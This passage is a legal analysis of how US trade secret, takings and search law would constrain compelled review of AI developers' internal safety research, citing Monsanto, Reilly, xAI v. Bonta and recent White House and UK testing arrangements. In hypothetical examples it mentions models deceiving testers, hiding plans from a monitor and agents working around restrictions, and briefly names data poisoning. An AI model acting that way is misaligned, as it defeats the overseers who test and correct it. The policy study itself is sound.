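# Trade secrets, regulator confidentiality and search limits on compelled AI safety review

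## Compelled safety review and what counts as a trade secret

Compelled safety review is the legally required examination of an AI developer's unpublished material. Most of that material is internal safety research: the developer's own evaluations, experiments, logs, incident analyses and risk assessments of its models, including models that only its staff use. The debate centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The reviewer might be a government regulator, an outside expert or a government-licensed private auditor.

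Three sets of rules would constrain a US law compelling AI safety review. Trade secrets count as property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Statutes and contracts restrict how officials and auditors handle the confidential material they receive. The Fourth Amendment limits inspections of business premises and demands for business records. As of December 2026 Congress has not passed such a law, so much of the argument below concerns how existing rules would apply to one.

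### What a reviewer would ask to see

A reviewer would probably start with evaluation results, which are scores from tests of what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and of how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. Scores alone show little, so the reviewer would also request the test questions, the grading rules and the runs that the developer left out of its summary. Experiment logs would contain those runs and show how many attempts it took to get a reassuring result.

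Developers now give part of their research to AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision, and the agents leave transcripts of their work. A transcript may be the only record of an agent working around a restriction, but it will often also contain unreleased code and half-finished research ideas. Training methods matter to a reviewer because training may have caused a behaviour found in testing. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, matter because some tests need direct access to them, though a reviewer could run many of these tests on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Interviews with staff fill in what nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a line of testing.

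The same documents contain both safety information and commercially valuable information. A log that records a model deceiving its testers may also record how the developer trained it. A company can therefore raise the same objection to disclosure whether it is acting in good faith or has something to hide.

Too little access can also mislead customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so he has a commercial interest in strict standards for them. But the problem is real, because an assessor cannot report on logs that the developer never produced.

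### How far access is still voluntary

Outside review of American frontier models currently depends mostly on developers' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials spend up to a month before release checking the most advanced systems for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). Developers may decline to take part. The government did not publish the framework, and on 9 September a group of policy organisations wrote to the president to ask for it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

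A second arrangement followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the signatories promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, oversight staff with enough authority to do the job, third-party evaluation, and an independent board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Desai points out that the text does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Without those terms, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different depth.

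The commitment had no dates until December, when the six companies (the December list has SpaceX in place of xAI) accepted a timetable after meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A developer could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing an engagement letter, and the timetable does not settle which logs, transcripts or employees the auditor gets to see.

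Events in Britain in the same months showed how easily voluntary access can lapse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which launched on 1 September, while giving access to similar American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that, in the same week, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

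Later that month, the White House sought an American review before the British institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that pre-release access would continue, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Much of this account is second-hand, and neither company had replied to Reuters when it ran the October story. If the reports are right, the institute lost and regained its access in about five weeks because of decisions by a company and a foreign government.

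### Three legal questions

A law that replaced consent with compulsion would raise three questions, and people often run them together.

1. May the state get the material?
2. Does the state owe compensation if it discloses the material?
3. Who may learn of the material afterwards?

A regulator's access depends on whether a statute gives it the power to demand the documents or enter the building, and on whether it uses that power within the limits of the Fourth Amendment. Those limits apply whether or not the documents hold trade secrets, so even a search of a company's canteen receipts can be unlawful.

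If a piece of research is not a trade secret, a developer has far less to claim compensation for. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are private property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, a 2026 *Lawfare* article by the law student Micah Musser, discusses the decision.

The rules on onward disclosure protect both trade secrets and confidential business information, a wider regulatory category that includes other commercial information a firm keeps private. A developer that fails to show that an incident report is a trade secret could therefore still have grounds to prevent its public release.

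Suppose a regulator lawfully obtains a developer's training method and locks it in a secure room. The secret still has its value. If the regulator later posts the method online, the original demand remains lawful, but the developer may have a claim for compensation, and the official who posted it may have broken a confidentiality statute.

### The federal definition

Congress defined a trade secret in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The definition dates from a 1996 criminal statute on trade secret theft. In 2016 Congress amended the definition and also gave trade secret owners a federal civil claim.

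Trade secrets can include "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", including methods, processes, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. Almost everything in an AI laboratory meets this part of the test, but two further conditions limit what qualifies.

The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. For a frontier developer, these would include access controls, confidentiality agreements and limits on who can copy files. The measures need not have been perfect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a model criminal jury instruction on the definition, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*. According to the instruction's commentary, prosecutors must prove reasonable measures but need not prove that the secret never got out.

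The information must also have independent economic value, "actual or potential", because other people do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Until 2016 the statute referred to "the public", which Congress replaced with people who could themselves profit from disclosing or using the information. In AI research, those people are likely to be rival laboratories. A training technique that the public does not know but every competitor already uses would therefore not meet this requirement.

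The Ninth Circuit instruction divides the same text into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from secrecy. It adds that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret even if every part of it is generally known. It also says that an employee's personal skills, talents and abilities are not trade secrets, although facts learned on the job may be. In a staff interview for a safety review, an engineer's general judgement about which tests are worth running would not be protected, but last month's unpublished results might be.

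### Applying the definition to AI research

No court appears to have applied section 1839(3) to a frontier developer's internal safety research, so the argument below is based on the statute's wording and the few related decisions.

Model weights have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it, so secrecy has obvious value, and developers guard the file accordingly. A company that publishes its weights for download gives up any secret in them. Distillation is a harder problem. An outsider who sees only a model's inputs and outputs trains a smaller model to imitate it, and Musser notes that the imitation can cost far less than the original. The statute does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. The original file would probably keep its protection, because distillation takes real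 work and produces different weights with similar behaviour, but a rival might lawfully reproduce much of the file's value.

A training recipe is the developer's particular mixture of data, training stages, settings and fixes. It also has a strong claim to protection, though the details are more open to dispute. Many of its ingredients will be in published papers, but the rule on combinations helps the developer. A recent California case suggests that much depends on how specific the disclosure is. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of generative AI to publish "high-level" information about their training data, including its sources and how they collected it. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused a preliminary injunction because, in Musser's account, xAI had not shown that such disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI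 has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On the court's reasoning, a statement that a company trained its model on coding tasks with automatic rewards would give away little, but the reward formula and the proportions of each task would give away much more.

Developers keep some test questions private so that models cannot train on the answers. Such a test set fits the statute's definition of a trade secret unusually well, since a leaked test loses most of its use and a rival could train on it or measure its own models with it. The set can still qualify if its questions came from public sources, provided the developer combined them in a novel way. The claim weakens if the developer gave the set to outside testers without confidentiality terms. If an outside organisation wrote the test, it may have a better claim than the developer, because the statute defines the owner as whoever holds rightful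 title to the secret or a licence in it. The score is separate information, so a regulator could report that a model failed a third of the tasks without revealing any of them.

It is less certain whether the results of a failed experiment can be a trade secret. Suppose a developer spends a month of computing time on a method for making models more honest, and the method does not work. A rival that learned of the result could save that month. Lawyers call such information negative know-how. Neither section 1839(3) nor the Ninth Circuit instruction mentions failed experiments, but the statute covers scientific information with potential value and does not limit that value to successful results. A detailed record of a failed experiment that took substantial resources therefore has a reasonable claim to protection. The claim is weak if the experiment was easy to run and its result predictable,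 because a competitor could readily find out the same thing. Protecting failed results is awkward for safety policy, since a reviewer has particular reason to ask about safeguards that failed.

The bare fact that a model deceived its developer is the weakest of the five. The statute ties value to other people who could profit from disclosing or using the information, so it is not enough on its own that the developer kept the fact secret and might lose customers if it came out. A rival cannot build much with the knowledge that someone else's model lied during a test. The developer's best reply is that a rival could use the news to win customers, and the statute's wording does not rule this out as a way of obtaining economic value from disclosure. But that reading would turn almost any embarrassing fact about a product into property, including dangerous defects, and a court would have good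 reason to resist it.

The details around the deception have a stronger claim to trade secret protection. They might include the training stage that produced the behaviour, the prompts that triggered it, and the monitoring method that caught it. Probably only part of an incident file is a trade secret, so most real disputes between developers and regulators would be about which paragraphs to redact.

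### Why AI developers rely on secrecy

Companies in other fields can often publish an invention and still own it, because patents and copyrights survive disclosure. AI developers have less of that protection. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not cover AI outputs, and Musser argues that it does not cover weights either, because copyright requires a human author and a mathematical training process produces the weights. Some AI inventions can be patented, but the applicant must describe the invention specifically enough to claim it, and it must be more than an "abstract" idea, which is difficult for a new algorithm or model architecture.

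Much of what gives one AI laboratory an advantage over another does not look like a patentable invention. Musser attributes progress in AI to better data curation, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and accumulated know-how. Trade-secret law can protect both these improvements and the model weights that result from them. The protection ends if the secret gets out, so the industry relies heavily on employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements.

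There is also a security argument for keeping training data secret. Outsiders can use carefully chosen inputs to find out whether a particular document was in a model's training data, a technique called membership inference. Someone who knows how a developer collects its data can also plant a few manipulated pages online for the next model to train on, which researchers call data poisoning. Musser warns that even high-level information about data collection can help them do this. These are sound reasons to be careful about publication, but weaker reasons to oppose confidential review by a regulator, where the question is whether the reviewer can keep the material safe. Trade secrecy has also had less defensible uses. Musser notes that companies have invoked it to keep outsiders from examining algorithms used in criminal cases.

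### No general privilege against a regulator

Trade-secret law gives owners remedies against people who steal a secret or betray a confidence, but no general right to refuse a lawful government demand. Under section 1833(a)(1) of title 18, the federal trade-secret chapter does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body, or let a private party sue over it. A frontier developer that received a valid order for its experiment logs could not defeat the order under this chapter merely by labeling them trade secrets.

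The words "otherwise lawful" limit the exception. Section 1833(a)(1) gives no agency power to inspect. An agency needs another statute that grants that power and must exercise it constitutionally, so a search that violated the Fourth Amendment would not be otherwise lawful. The exception also applies only to claims under the federal chapter, so it does not bar a claim for compensation under the Constitution.

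Section 1833(a)(1) covers governmental entities, and a private auditor is not clearly one. Several proposals would have private bodies do much of the reviewing under government licence, and whether the section would protect them appears to be undecided. A careful legislature would settle the question in the statute that created the auditors.

Staff who speak to officials have their own, narrower protection. Under section 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This covers an engineer who reports a suspected offence, but it may not cover one who answers general questions in a routine safety interview when no violation is suspected. The law requiring the interview would then need to protect that engineer.

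Sharing a trade secret with a reviewer does not normally end its protection. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and sharing it under a duty of confidence, as companies routinely do with suppliers and lawyers, is consistent with that. The federal definition of misappropriation reflects this by including the disclosure or use of a secret, without consent, by a person who knew they had acquired it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. An auditor who accepted such a duty and then passed a training recipe to a competitor would face a civil claim, and a court could add up to twice the damages if the conduct was wilful and malicious. A prosecutor would have to prove more under the general theft offence in section 1832, including an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

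Trade-secret protection is weaker when the recipient is the government. Section 1833(a)(1) removes federal trade-secret claims over otherwise lawful government activity, so a developer cannot count on the ordinary misappropriation suit to stop an agency from disclosing its secrets. Under section 1838, the chapter also does not affect a government employee's otherwise lawful disclosures under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agency records unless an exemption applies. The duty of confidence therefore has to come from some other law. If that law is missing or has gaps and the agency publishes the material, secrecy is lost, and a later court order cannot restore it.

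## When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that duty to the states. A legislature can take a trade secret if it is willing to pay. Litigation is usually about whether a disclosure law amounts to a taking and whether the owner can get compensation. Much depends on who receives the secret, because publication destroys it and confidential review usually does not.

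### Two routes to a taking

Courts automatically treat some government actions, called per se takings, as takings, however good their purpose. One kind is physical appropriation, as when officials seize part of a crop or give strangers a right to enter someone's land. Another is regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of a property. The Supreme Court applied this second rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where a ban on coastal building had stopped a man from building on his two beachfront lots.

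Most regulation costs the owner less than that, and courts assess it under a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it, and the Court found no taking. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upset reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action (roughly, whether it resembled a seizure or an ordinary adjustment of economic burdens for the common good). It did not say how much weight each factor carries, and in some cases a single factor decides the outcome.

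Trade secrets do not fit neatly into either route. Publishing a secret can destroy its value immediately, even though nobody occupies or carries off anything. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit chose the *Penn Central* test for an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report costs, revenues and reasons when they raise the price of an expensive drug by 10 per cent or more in a year. Oregon publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires their release.

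PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that every such release would be a total loss. The court doubted that the total-loss rule covers intangible property, citing the warning in *Lucas* that new regulation might make personal property worthless. It also reasoned that a state could publish part of a compilation and leave much of its value intact. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had released none of them. Because PhRMA sued before any release, it had to show that every possible release would be a taking, and it lost the case.

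Confidential review is even harder to challenge as a taking. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that an owner loses the property right in a secret by disclosing it to people with no obligation to protect it. That rule does not cover disclosure to a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

### Monsanto's three periods

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the only case in which the Supreme Court has ruled on an alleged taking of trade secrets. Federal law requires a manufacturer to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and to submit its formula and health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto objected to what the agency could do with that data. The Court decided the case almost entirely on investment-backed expectations. Congress had rewritten the disclosure rules in 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto's expectations depended on when it had submitted each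 set of data.

Until 1972 the statute did not address disclosure, and the Court held that Monsanto could not treat this as a promise to keep its data secret. Monsanto therefore had no takings claim for data it submitted in those years. The Court reasoned that a company in an industry under long public scrutiny should have seen a substantial chance that the government would eventually release safety data. A separate federal statute punishes officials who leak trade secrets, but the Court did not read it as a guarantee of confidentiality to the companies that submit them.

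Between the two amendments, a manufacturer could mark its data as a trade secret, and the statute then barred the EPA from disclosing it. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that explicit assurance, so if the EPA later broke it, the disclosure could be a taking.

The 1978 amendments allowed the EPA to publish all health, safety and environmental data, including trade secrets, while still protecting information such as manufacturing processes. A company that submitted data after the amendments knew the terms. In the passage the Ninth Circuit quoted, the Supreme Court said handing over data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", so long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

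So the government risked having to pay only for data it had promised to keep secret. This creates a trade-off for the drafters of an AI safety law. Promising absolute confidentiality will probably lead developers to share more, but it also creates the expectation that supported Monsanto's claim. If the law reserves the right to publish, the government is less likely to owe compensation, but developers have more reason to write down as little as they can.

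The claim from the middle period covered use of the data as well as publication. As Musser recounts, the EPA could not use data covered by the promise of secrecy to approve generic competitors without compensating the original applicant. An AI regulator could face a similar problem without leaking anything, for example if it learned of one developer's unpublished method for blocking dangerous requests and wrote that method into a standard for every other company. If the statute had promised that the material would be used only to review the developer that supplied it, that developer would have an argument for compensation. No court has considered such a case.

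### The tobacco case

Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck the law down. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

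The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. One thought that publishing a formula destroys the property, which made the law a per se taking. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but concluded that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The decision therefore does not settle which test applies, and the Ninth Circuit has since sided with the second approach.

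*Reilly* is the strongest precedent for an AI developer fighting publication. Massachusetts had a serious public health purpose and was regulating a product that kills its users, yet it still lost, so a legislature cannot assume that a safety purpose will be enough to uphold a disclosure law. The precedent is limited, however, because Massachusetts proposed to make the formulas public and offered no procedure for paying for them. If the law had kept the ingredient lists inside the health department, the companies would have kept their secrets, and their claim would have been much weaker.

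The same court was less receptive three years later, when a Maine law required disclosures from pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that negotiate drug prices for insurers. In the controlling opinion, which the Ninth Circuit cites, the judges reasoned that companies in such a heavily regulated field should have expected that they might have to disclose trade secrets.

### Whether a licence condition cures the problem

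A legislature might try to avoid a takings claim by making disclosure a condition of a licence to release a model. A developer could then accept the disclosure terms or stay out of the market. *Monsanto* supports this approach. The Court noted that a company that valued its data more than American sales could sell its pesticide abroad. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in the same way that a drug maker that wanted to protect its secrets could sell in states other than Oregon.

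The objection is that the government can make almost any demand look voluntary by threatening to withhold something. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits that tactic. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach house, and the commission would allow it only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court found a taking. It distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that building on one's own land is not a government benefit, even if the owner needs a permit. Under later cases, a condition on a land-use permit must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court applied the doctrine to conditions that legislatures impose as well as those that officials attach case by case.

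*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme to support raisin prices that required growers to surrender part of their crop, 47 per cent of it in one year, in return for permission to sell the rest. The government argued that this was a voluntary exchange like the one in *Monsanto*. The Court disagreed because selling raisins is ordinary commerce, not a special government benefit. But it also distinguished the programme from a law that requires sellers of hazardous substances to disclose information about the hazards.

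Developers and regulators can both cite *Horne* in a dispute over AI. A developer would argue that selling software has never required the government's permission, so a licence to sell it is like permission to sell raisins. The Ninth Circuit grouped drugs with pesticides partly because drug regulation dates back to 1906, and AI has no comparable history. A regulator would answer that *Horne* depended on the nature of the product, and that a model able to help design a pathogen should be treated like a hazardous substance.

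The regulator's position is stronger the more closely the required disclosure relates to the hazard. A rule that a developer must disclose its tests for biological misuse before releasing a model fits *Monsanto* well. A rule that it must publish its full training recipe does not, because most of the recipe has little to do with that risk. Confidential submission would also help the regulator, since it would reduce the burden that a court compares with the risk.

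The voluntary-exchange argument applies poorly to two kinds of material. One is research that predates the law, since a developer cannot now decide not to release a model it has already released. The other is research on models that a developer uses only in-house. The developer is not asking to sell those models, so the government cannot offer market access in exchange for disclosure. A statute could require a licence to train or operate them, but a developer would then argue, citing *Nollan*, that using its own property is not a government benefit. As of December 2026 no court has ruled on either point.

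PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision, arguing that the Ninth Circuit left drug companies with no protectable expectation of secrecy. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the petition's second question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" such expectations. That overstates the ruling, because the judges wrote that expectations would vary with the secret and the public interest at stake. Still, an AI licensing law would raise the same question, and xAI filed a brief in March, according to the docket for the US Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026).

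On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Washington Legal Foundation, calls this a sign of interest and quotes an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75 per cent of such cases.

### Rights of physical access

Some safety proposals go beyond disclosing documents and call for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's premises or systems. These evaluators need a right of access, and *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) made such rights more vulnerable to takings challenges. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a per se taking, even though the visits were brief and intermittent, because the state had appropriated the growers' right to exclude people from their land. The Court refused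 to weigh that appropriation against the law's benefits.

The Court limited that holding, which would otherwise threaten every factory inspection in the country. It reasoned partly that owners never had a right to keep out officials making a reasonable search, so a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes nothing from them. It also allowed the government to require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, provided the condition meets the connection and proportionality tests from the land-use cases. The Court expected reasonable health and safety inspections, such as those of pesticides, drugs and nuclear material, to pass those tests easily. The organisers' visits did not qualify because they addressed no risk that the farms posed to the public.

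A government inspector who visits a data centre to check safety records would probably be within these exceptions. They are less certain to cover a private evaluator with a permanent desk, who is continuously present and is not a public official. If the law creates no licence, there is also no benefit to attach the access condition to. Drafters could reduce the risk by giving the evaluator access to only the systems and records needed to assess specified hazards. It is also unclear whether a login to a developer's servers counts as physical access. If it does not, a court would probably apply *Penn Central* to it.

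### xAI v. Bonta

xAI's lawsuit against California over AB 2013 is the first to test these doctrines on an AI statute, and it concerns only publication. California enacted the law in September 2024. The duty to post a "high-level summary" of training data took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that California's AB 2013 requires developers to cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Developers must also explain any cleaning of the data, give its collection dates, and disclose any use of synthetic data. They may estimate the size of datasets that keep changing. The law exempts certain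 security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it also has no exception for trade secrets. AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

#### The company's arguments

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in its data sources, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It argued that rivals who knew the sources would acquire any they lacked. Its boldest argument, based on *Cedar Point*, was that a law forcing publication is a per se taking because it appropriates the right to exclude others, which is the essence of a trade secret. The Oregon case does not fully settle this, because PhRMA had not argued that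 Oregon's law was a physical taking. But the Ninth Circuit also quoted one of its earlier decisions to the effect that nobody thinks of disclosure rules as physical takings, which leaves xAI little room for this argument.

xAI argued in the alternative that AB 2013 failed the *Penn Central* test. It had begun building models in early 2023, nearly a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and the law applied to them retroactively. It cited *Reilly* to argue that a state destroying valuable secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". It said that competitors can judge a model from a list of datasets but consumers cannot. It also noted that AB 2013, unlike the Oregon law, gives companies no way to mark information as confidential. Under the Oregon law, the state decides case by case whether the public interest requires release.

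Hattingh, writing before the ruling, thought the per se claim unlikely to succeed, because a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how the filter works, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. On expectations, he argued that no tradition protected high-level summaries of AI training data, and that a company entering a new, unregulated industry in 2023 should have expected rules to follow. He conceded two points to xAI: the voluntary-exchange argument is weak for models already released, and disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public interest without revealing the information to competitors. The second point matters for safety review generally, because a legislature that could have used confidential reporting will find it harder to justify publication.

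xAI also claimed that the law is too vague to satisfy due process. The statute does not define "dataset", and the company said it could not tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages. This sits uneasily with the takings claim. If nobody can tell how much detail the law requires, it is difficult to show that it requires a secret. The company had itself posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave no secrets away. Its answer was that California might later find that disclosure inadequate and demand more.

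#### The speech claim

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which limits laws that compel companies to publish. The strength of that limit depends on the level of scrutiny courts apply. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and most laws fail. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which is broadly speech about products and transactions. They usually require a substantial interest and a reasonable fit, a test called intermediate scrutiny, and may require less if the state compels only factual and uncontroversial information. xAI argued for strict scrutiny, saying that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech. It added that the law's exemptions for security and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others. California replied in its brief that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic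 commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

Internal safety research would be harder to classify than a list of data sources. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit treated economic information about drugs on the market as commercial speech and upheld the whole reporting duty under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting on that point, accepted that a state may require prices and sales figures but thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy calls for strict scrutiny. On his approach, a state might be able to require a developer's test scores, but requiring the developer to explain why it judged a model safe would face strict scrutiny. Research on models that are not for sale is even further from commercial speech.

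Keeping reports confidential does not fully remove the speech problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court held that California probably could not force online services to write reports assessing how their products might harm children, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential, because companies had to form and state opinions on a contested subject. Requests for documents that a developer has already written avoid much of this problem, so legislators could rely more on them than on new assessments.

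#### The ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The takings claim failed at the first step because he found no threatened trade secret. Popular AI reports that on the speech claim he treated the disclosures as probably commercial, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. A company must show that it will probably succeed to get an injunction at that stage, so his refusal is not a ruling that the law is constitutional, a difference that Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* stresses.

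The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which suggests she was concerned about the breadth of the state's argument. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused proceedings in his court in the meantime, but developers must still publish their summaries.

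Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that a ruling for strict scrutiny on xAI's speech claim could endanger nearly any disclosure law, whereas a win for xAI on takings or vagueness would do less damage to other AI statutes. That seems right, because a takings ruling would depend on the particular secret, and a state could respond by publishing less or paying compensation. Strict scrutiny would apply to every disclosure in the same category, including those that reveal nothing of commercial value. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) urges the appeals court to instead apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. If the court only affirms the denial of an injunction, xAI can return to the district court and try to prove that a specific disclosure would reveal a specific secret.

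### Should secrets be constitutional property?

*Monsanto* divided scholars from the start. Musser describes one camp that welcomed the decision and another that objected to treating information as constitutional property. The case in favour starts from the fact that companies invest in secrets, license them and sell them. State law also treats secrets as assets, and Oregon even defines them as property for tax purposes. If the government could give a company's formula to its rivals without compensating the company, it could destroy the business more thoroughly than by seizing its building.

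Critics answer that trade-secret law was not meant to give anyone exclusive ownership of a fact. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1917 that calling a trade secret "property" obscured the fact that the law enforced good faith between people in a confidential relationship. A rival who discovers the same technique independently, or works it out from the product, owes the first company nothing. Compensating the owner for publication would therefore protect it more fully against the public than trade-secret law protects it against a competitor.

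There is also a practical worry that as legislatures widen the definition of a trade secret for private lawsuits, the Takings Clause automatically covers more corporate information, and laws that would expose dangerous products become more expensive. Oddly, an inventor who publishes an invention in return for a patent may end up with less constitutional protection than one who keeps it secret. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that owners cannot bring a takings claim when the government infringes their patents, and in 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises".

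The critics have the stronger argument about where the doctrine came from, but *Monsanto* is still the law and the Supreme Court continues to cite it with approval. A legislature has to assume it will stand when drafting laws.

### Drafting around the problem

Musser suggests that lawmakers consider alternatives before requiring publication, because a numerical performance standard or a liability rule can change a company's behaviour without exposing its methods. Where a law does require disclosure, he mainly recommends that it avoid promising permanent secrecy and create a procedure for compensation. He offers both as ways to reduce litigation risk and does not predict how courts would rule.

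The advice on secrecy draws on the 1978 amendments at issue in *Monsanto*. If a statute makes clear in advance when a regulator may publish a developer's material, the developer cannot later claim to be surprised by publication. Some scholars think a takings claim fails if the government never promised confidentiality. Others reply that the government cannot make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence, which revives the dispute over *Nollan* and *Horne*. Advance notice also does not help the government with secrets a developer created before the law existed.

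A law that does not promise confidentiality can also damage a secret before anyone publishes it. If a developer gives material to an agency that has no duty of confidence, a competitor may later argue that the developer did not take reasonable measures to protect the secret. A better law would require the regulator to keep weights, code and training methods secret but expressly allow it to publish findings about hazards. Under such a law, *Monsanto* would support a takings claim if the agency released the weights, but probably not if it announced that a model had failed a safety test.

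A compensation procedure changes what a court is likely to do if the state loses. In *Reilly*, the First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts law, which had no such procedure. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent payment disputes to arbitration first. *Monsanto* also held that an owner who can sue for payment afterwards cannot block the taking. This favors federal law, because the Tucker Act already lets owners sue the United States for compensation. State remedies vary, and xAI emphasized that AB 2013 has no compensation scheme. Musser's advice is therefore most useful to state legislatures.

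The money could still be a serious obstacle. An arbitrator would have to value a training technique that no one has ever sold, and that might be worth a great deal one month and be obsolete a few months later. A state agency facing a bill of unknown size might decide never to publish anything. Musser mentions two doctrines that might excuse a government from paying, one for takings in an emergency and another that gives states more latitude when they regulate to protect public health. The emergency doctrine would suit an imminent danger better than a routine transparency report. The public health doctrine might not be enough either, since a court struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law as a taking even though its purpose was to protect public health.

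## What government officials may do with secrets they receive

Compensation comes only after an owner has lost a secret. The rules meant to prevent the loss apply to the officials who hold the material. Suppose a developer sends a federal agency a confidential safety report. The report lists scores from hacking tests and describes how a model hid its plans from a monitor. It also contains the training settings that produced the behaviour and a transcript full of unreleased code.

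### The Trade Secrets Act

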